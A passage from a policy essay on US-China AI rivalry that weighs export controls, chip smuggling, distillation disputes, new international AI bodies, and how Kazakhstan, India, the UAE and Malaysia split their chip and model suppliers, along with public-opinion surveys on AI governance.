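### Whether restriction has preserved a lead

American models are still ahead, by about eight months on CAISI's estimate. The gap has not clearly grown since 2023, even though the controls have tightened.

That comparison cannot show what would have happened without controls. Chinese laboratories might have caught up by now if they had been free to buy Nvidia's best chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The gap in ability can also grow while the gap in months stays the same. If AI now improves twice as fast as it did in 2024, an eight-month lead represents as much progress as a sixteen-month lead did then.

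The controls have had their clearest effect on chip production. Kessler estimated in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. China cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, so it gets fewer usable chips from each factory. Engineers can compensate for weaker chips by linking more of them together, but that uses up more of an already scarce supply.

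Smuggling has filled part of the gap. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide their sales. If the central estimate is about right, the number of chips smuggled in 2024 was equal to a large part of Huawei's output in 2025, and each smuggled chip was probably better than one of Huawei's.

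Licensed sales could soon exceed smuggling. Two Chinese companies with allowances of 100,000 H200s each could together obtain more chips than the central estimate for a whole year of smuggling. Any judgement of how far export controls explain the present gap should account for the leaks in those controls and the recent US decision to loosen them. The controls have never been tested under the conditions that Anthropic's first scenario for 2028 assumes.

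Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, requires no smuggling. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. Bessent had already warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". Beijing rejects the accusations, and Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. American developers also commonly use it to make small models from their own large ones. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though it can breach a company's terms of service.

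People disagree about how much it has helped China. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason why Chinese models have caught up, while two people who know Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, a plausible figure assumed here for illustration, they would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 460 times as many.

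Copied answers on that scale could not have replaced the basic training of a large model, the stage that uses most of the chips. They could have helped a great deal with the later stages, in which a model learns to reason, write code and use tools, because good examples are much more valuable there than ordinary text. Distillation would also tend to keep a follower a fixed distance behind, because the follower can copy each new American model only after its release and cannot pass the original by copying alone. The steady gap since 2023 fits this explanation, but it would also fit two groups of capable engineers working at the same speed, one of which started later.

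American restrictions may also have changed what China builds. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* examines "forks", copies of a software project that developers make to work on it independently. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 143 per 1,000 projects among Chinese developers and by 12 per 1,000 among American ones. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly limited access to computing power.

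After the controls of October 2022, Chinese research also concentrated more on compressing models and running them cheaply, which helps a Kenyan start-up as well as a laboratory short of chips. The study cannot separate the effect of the controls from that of other events in those weeks, such as a new model that excited developers. Still, it is plausible that controls meant to slow China also made its AI easier for other countries to adopt.

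Export controls have kept China short of computing power, which has probably slowed its laboratories somewhat. Nobody has shown that the controls have widened the American lead in models. They may also have helped China compete for users abroad, where low prices and openness matter more than an eight-month lead.

### Binding rules and sales

The rules-first argument assumes that democracies would use their lead to write rules. The bodies founded since 2025 have written hardly any.

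| Body | Who takes part | What it can do | Binding rules on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 25 signatories in August 2026 | Encourage joint projects and coordinate members' export controls | None |
| AI Opportunity Statement | 35 signatories | Express shared aims | None |
| WAICO | 38 members in August 2026 | Run training and match buyers with suppliers | None so far |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Summarise the evidence | None |
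| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and other groups | Discuss and report | None |

WAICO rests on a signed international agreement, but the agreement creates an organisation and does not regulate its members' AI. WAICO and Pax Silica both devote much of their effort to promoting products. One of WAICO's three tasks is to match supply with demand, and China is the member with the most to supply. Pax Silica's partners hope to export a shared stack. There is nothing wrong with this, since countries need chips and models and somebody has to sell them, but a government that joins either coalition gets a supplier more than a set of protections.

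The existing binding rules on AI come from individual governments and the European Union. Yurieva's *Who moves next in the global AI race?* describes the EU's AI Act as the first comprehensive binding law on AI. China makes its developers pass political tests before they launch a model. American export controls bind companies worldwide, but they restrict who may have the technology and place few limits on how a buyer may use it, so a police force that is allowed to buy chips can use them to track journalists.

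Europe's position shows how little the American coalition agrees on. The EU has the strictest AI law of any Pax Silica member, while the group's American leader has promised to "resist the extraterritorial reach of censorship and burdensome regulations". Yurieva expects the EU to stay in the coalition and keep regulating. If democracies did enter negotiations with a large lead, they would first have to settle this disagreement among themselves. On present evidence, the United States would argue for fewer rules, and the EU would be more likely to support Amodei's proposal for legal speed limits on AI research.

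Technical standards are an exception, and China has been better at using them. According to Semafor, Chinese companies helped shape UN standards for facial recognition that many developing countries adopted, and Beijing led the drafting of UN rules on automated driving. Such rules get little attention because they concern matters like data formats and test procedures. But a country that writes them into law, or buys only equipment that meets them, accepts rules that others drafted.

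Products can have a similar effect without any vote, because a ministry that runs Chinese or American models will tend to adopt the safety tests that the models' developers already use. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real variety or whether its members will drift into Chinese standards. The outcome will depend heavily on how many of the 38 members, whose technical skills vary widely, can afford a second supplier.

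## What countries in between do and what their people say

Kazakhstan has suppliers on both sides. It joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026, and Newsfile's *Kazakhstan Joins Pax Silica and AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026) records that it also signed the looser AI Opportunity statement. Three weeks later its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, travelled to Shanghai to sign WAICO's founding agreement. In August, The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) called Kazakhstan the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO.

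### Kazakhstan's two sets of partners

Kazakhstan launched its national language model, AlemLLM, with the Chinese developer 01.AI, while its teachers use American AI under licences from OpenAI, according to *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Alekeyev, 2026).

Kazakhstan's largest planned data centres depend on American technology. In mid-June, Stan (2026) reported in *Kazakhstan signs $10bn AI deal with Nvidia-backed Firebird* that the government had signed accords worth up to $10 billion with Firebird, a start-up backed by Nvidia. Firebird has since opened a data centre in Armenia, with a Kazakh minister present. Constantin (2026) stresses in *Armenia's new AI factory is a US export licence made physical* that the site exists because Washington granted a licence. The older American controls require licences for Kazakhstan too, so US officials can decide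 how many chips the project gets and when.

Chinese companies offer money across the whole economy. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev's visit to Shanghai in July produced more than 70 commercial agreements. JasAlash.kz's *Қазақстан мен Қытай 15 млрд доллардан асатын 70-тен астам келісімге қол қойды* (2026) puts their value at over $15 billion and lists a partnership between Huawei and the AI ministry first. Euronews' *Xi hails 'new level' in ties as China and Kazakhstan sign €11.4bn* (2026) also mentions a battery factory and a port terminal on the Caspian Sea, so AI accounts for only part of the total. The Associated Press reported that, according to Kazakh officials, direct investment from China reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. That money has already arrived, whereas the $10 billion is an upper limit on a project that has barely begun.

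Kazakhstan's main site is Data Center Valley, a campus in the north-east. The Times of Central Asia's *Data Center Valley* gives June 2027 as the opening date for the first 50 megawatts and one gigawatt as the eventual size, about as much as Olkaria was meant to draw. Kazakhstan has cheap electricity, which Kenya lacks. According to The Times of Central Asia, it also mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of what American civilian reactors received. Washington would therefore have something to lose by pushing Kazakhstan away.

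The two partnerships could still conflict at this site. In Shanghai, Tokayev invited Chinese technology companies to expand in Kazakhstan and presented Data Center Valley as one of the main attractions (Birbayeva, 2026, *Tokayev Courts Chinese Investment in AI and Digital Infrastructure*). Under the November 2026 American rule on renting out chips, Kazakhstan might have to keep its large Chinese customers on Chinese chips or ask Washington to approve those customers.

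So far the pressure has been mostly verbal. Alekeyev wrote on 9 November that Washington had still not sent its draft letter telling partners to pick a side. He thinks Kazakhstan copes by offering Washington a place to promote AI norms and offering Beijing its presence in a new institution. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press that her country was benefiting from both sides but was in a "very precarious spot".

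### India, the Emirates and Malaysia

Other countries have divided the stack differently.

| Country | Chips and data centres | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Planned centres with Nvidia-backed Firebird, and a partnership with Huawei | AlemLLM, launched with China's 01.AI, and OpenAI products |
| India | Mostly American chips, in centres that Indian and American firms run | American, Indian and Chinese open-weight models |
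| United Arab Emirates | American chips, with G42 and American cloud companies as operators | American models and local ones, some built on Chinese models |
| Malaysia | Mostly American chips, many in foreign-owned centres | American and Chinese models |

India keeps Chinese companies out of its 5G networks and has banned hundreds of Chinese apps since 2020. But in January 2025 its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would host DeepSeek's open-weight model on Indian servers. This gave Indian developers a cheap model they could use without sending their data to China. Late in 2025 Google promised $15 billion for a data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam, and Microsoft promised $17.5 billion for cloud and AI. These are plans, like Kazakhstan's, but India's huge market makes them more likely to go ahead despite a political quarrel. The promises came only months after the United States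 raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50% in August 2025, partly because India was buying Russian oil.

The United Arab Emirates chose American hardware over Chinese. In late 2023 Peng Xiao, the chief executive of G42, said the company was phasing out Chinese equipment because it could not work fully with both the United States and China. Microsoft invested in G42 a few months later. Despite its wealth and its break with Chinese suppliers, the country still had to wait for American approval to get advanced chips. A preliminary agreement in May 2025 would have given G42 about 100,000 a year, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000.

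In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a national AI system that would run DeepSeek's model on Huawei's Ascend chips. American officials took notice, and within about a day her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei. Two months later Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips, a step Washington had wanted in order to stop smuggling.

In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its licence requirement to Malaysia, despite its cooperation, and to Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" of chips to forbidden buyers. Singapore is a founding member of Pax Silica, so membership did not guarantee easier access to chips. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so Microsoft could fill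 a data centre in Malaysia with advanced chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would need one. The exemption makes sense as a way to prevent smuggling, but it also pushes these countries towards American cloud companies and away from owning compute themselves.

### Countries as brokers

Some scholars think that countries in between can do more than collect offers. In *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026), Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics describes "technological swing states", which have technical ability and ties to both powers but cannot impose rules on anyone. She argues that such a state gains influence if both powers trust it to check AI systems. Even a developer cannot fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer, and neither Washington nor Beijing can check the other's claims about its AI. Governments therefore rely on audits, certificates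 and disclosure rules, much as drug regulators rely on clinical trials without knowing exactly how every medicine works.

Tran finds three strategies. South Korea delays and hedges. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, but it depends on the United States for its security. When Washington restricted sales of chipmaking equipment in 2022, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their factories in China. Singapore works with different partners on different tasks and writes rules that companies can use across borders, such as its 2019 Model AI Governance Framework. India tries to redirect the discussion. As host of the 2023 G20 summit, it moved attention from security and precaution towards development and inclusion.

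South Korea won the most concrete concession of the three, more because it makes memory chips that both powers need than because it acted as a broker. Washington withdrew the open-ended waivers in 2025 and replaced them with yearly approvals. Singapore's rulebook has been influential, but it did not stop the new licence requirement. India's case is the hardest to judge, because including development in a summit declaration does not oblige anyone to build data centres in countries such as Malawi. Tran doesn't claim that a central position leads directly to influence, or that the three governments planned their strategies in advance.

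Her theory also applies only to countries with advanced research, important infrastructure or a strong voice in international negotiations. Kazakhstan is trying to gain such a voice, and in November it hosted a summit on AI security with Jordan. But its bargaining power still comes from uranium, minerals and railways. A country that has none of these assets and lacks the skilled staff to audit a model can gain from competition between the powers only while both want its vote or its business.

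### Chips that stop at borders and models that cross them

A commentary in Caixin Global argues that AI will divide into blocs only in hardware, because governments can stop chips at a port while models keep spreading through open weights and distillation. It predicts two separate hardware systems running software that both sides share. It argues that this is the worst combination, because everyone pays for duplicate infrastructure and neither side gets the security it wanted.

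Countries in the American coalition already combine American chips with Chinese models. In 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, built a version of its SEA-LION model for South-East Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen, after basing earlier versions on American models. G42 and an Abu Dhabi university also built their reasoning model, K2 Think, on Qwen. The governments of Singapore and the United Arab Emirates both rely on American chips, but Nvidia's chips can run Chinese models.

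The argument goes too far in places. Caixin Global suggests that distillation leaves almost no trace, but Anthropic says it traced such copying to particular accounts, so a developer can evidently detect it on a large scale. The hardware is only partly divided, since the US now licenses some chip sales to China. Software crosses borders only while developers keep releasing it. Countries in between can count on having models that are some months old, which would have been enough for most of the uses in the field trials, but not on having the newest ones.

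The AI model a country uses is weak evidence of which bloc it sides with. A more useful sign is who can cut off its chips and cloud services. By that test, the United Arab Emirates is firmly in the American camp, even when its engineers build on the Chinese model Qwen.

### Whether the choice is narrowing

Experts interviewed by the Associated Press thought countries may not be able to choose freely between the two powers for much longer. The November rule is stronger evidence for their view than the unsent letter. The rule took effect on publication, and the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, stricter export controls or bans on individual companies. A Brazilian data-centre company now has to weigh the business of each large Chinese customer against the risk to its supply of American chips.

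Singapore's experience is less clear because reports conflict. Caixin Global says that American officials assured Singapore in May that Pax Silica did not require it to choose, then sent it a letter in August telling it to choose. Alekeyev reports that the letter had not gone out. Either way, Singapore could not easily comply, because its companies use Chinese models and a ban on them would be very hard to enforce when anyone can download them.

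But Kazakhstan has kept both memberships, and more countries joined WAICO soon after its founding. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the Associated Press that Beijing has to court third countries because Washington already has a network of allies. A government that both sides want can ask for more than a government that has already committed to one side.

Countries seem to have less and less choice of chips but still a wide choice of models. That should worry governments that plan to build data centres soon, because a data centre commits its owner for years, and neighbouring countries' choices may make it harder to switch during that time. A ministry that only needs a chatbot for its clinics can wait before choosing.

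### Other suppliers and shared projects

Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, argues that India and the Gulf states are giving countries of the Global South new alternatives to the United States and China. The United Arab Emirates announced a $1 billion programme for AI in Africa in November 2025. India's main offering is public software, such as MOSIP, an open-source digital identity system from Bangalore that countries including the Philippines have used. MOSIP is not AI, but reliable records make many AI services possible, and a country can maintain the code without India's permission.

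The Gulf's offer brings less independence. At Olkaria, for example, Kenya would have depended on decisions in both Abu Dhabi and Washington. A country in that position may still get a better price or a more patient investor, which matters when the alternative is no data centre.

Poorer countries have also tried to pool their resources. African governments that met in Kigali in April 2025 called for a $60 billion AI fund but had not yet found most of the money. Cassava Technologies, an African company, planned to install about 12,000 Nvidia chips across South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, roughly a quarter of the number that Biden's abandoned rule would have let Kenya alone buy. A shared African operator would give start-ups in Nairobi a supplier governed by African countries' laws, but it would still need American chips.

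Yew and colleagues describe another joint effort, an AI playbook that Singapore and Rwanda prepared for the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries. It treats sovereignty as something small states gain by combining their demand and talent. Companies tend to define sovereignty by what they sell, such as a domestic data centre run by foreign engineers. Yew and colleagues cite critics who think the national label on such packages hides dependence on American firms. A buyer can test the label by asking whether its own staff could run the system if the supplier left, and whether another company could provide spare parts.

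Chatham House, a British policy institute, is more optimistic about the long run. It argued in June 2026 that the supply of AI may become multipolar, because frightened governments are spending more on defence technology and looking for suppliers they trust. If investors lost patience with the huge sums going into frontier models, attention could shift to cheaper models that are good enough for most jobs, and smaller countries could compete there. The institute calls this forecast speculative. Frontier model producers have become more concentrated by nationality since 2023, so the shift has not yet reached that part of the market. It would also benefit South Korea and Israel long before poorer countries such as Togo.

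### What people and officials want

Governments sign the agreements, but their citizens may have other preferences. In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted various powers to regulate the use of AI effectively. Its sample included more than 28,000 adults outside the United States. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China.

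The Pew result is good news for Europe's strict approach, but less so than it first appears. Nine of the 25 countries surveyed belong to the EU, so many respondents were judging their own institutions. Sixteen of the 25 are high-income countries and none is low-income, and the survey left out China, Central Asia and the Arab countries. The interviews also took place more than a year before Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models, so trust in the United States may have changed since.

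People often had more confidence in their own governments. The median was 55%, with 89% in India and 74% in Indonesia. This is a reason to doubt that these publics would welcome rules from a distant coalition, democratic or not. But the answers may not be very settled, because people who have barely heard of AI may be expressing a general feeling about their government. Only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans said they had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with about half of Americans.

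Each year, the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore surveys people in South-East Asia who work in government, research, business, the media and civil society. It asks which power ASEAN, the region's association of states, should choose if it were forced to align with China or the United States. In early 2025, 52.3% of 2,023 respondents chose the United States. A year earlier, 50.5% had chosen China. Such small swings mean little, since the respondents are not a random sample and the survey gives every country equal weight, so Laos counts as much as Indonesia.

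The differences between countries are much larger. About 72% of the Indonesians and 71% of the Malaysians in the 2025 survey chose China, while a large majority of Filipinos chose the United States. But when the 2024 survey asked how ASEAN should respond to the rivalry, only 8% said that it had to pick a side, and the most popular answer was to strengthen its unity. Masalimova told the Associated Press, "We don't want this binary choice," and most of the region's elites evidently agree.

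These answers do not predict what governments do about AI. In 2024, 79% of the Vietnamese respondents would have sided with the United States, yet Vietnam joined WAICO in July 2026. Joining is compatible with favoring the United States, because it gave Vietnam access to training and suppliers without obliging it to align with China. The survey question was also about alignment in general, and a Malaysian official could prefer China on trade or Gaza while wanting American chips.

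Surveys about AI itself find more hope in many developing countries than in rich ones. In the spring of 2024, the polling company Ipsos asked 23,685 adults in 32 countries whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In Indonesia 80% agreed and in Thailand 77%, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. But Ipsos interviewed people mostly online, and it warns that its samples in countries such as Indonesia, India and South Africa are more urban, educated and well-off than the general population. The survey therefore missed many of the farmers and rural patients whose interests are a large part of the case for sharing AI.

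The United Nations Development Programme's 2025 *Human Development Report* included a survey of 21 countries. In those with low or medium levels of development, about two-thirds of respondents expected to use AI for education, health or work within a year. Actual use was much lower, especially in low-income countries. With expectations that high, people could become angry if the technology arrives late or only in the capital, and they would probably blame a government that had accepted delay for diplomatic reasons.

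People can be optimistic about AI without wanting their governments to have all of it. In Kazakhstan, where elections are neither free nor fair, the freedom to buy from both powers belongs mainly to President Tokayev's government, and a journalist in Almaty may gain little from it.

These surveys asked people whether they liked AI, whom they trusted to regulate it and which power they would join if they had to. None asked about the trade-off at the centre of the dispute, for example whether parents would let their children's school wait five years for a better AI tutor in return for a lower chance that authoritarian states shape the world's rules for AI.
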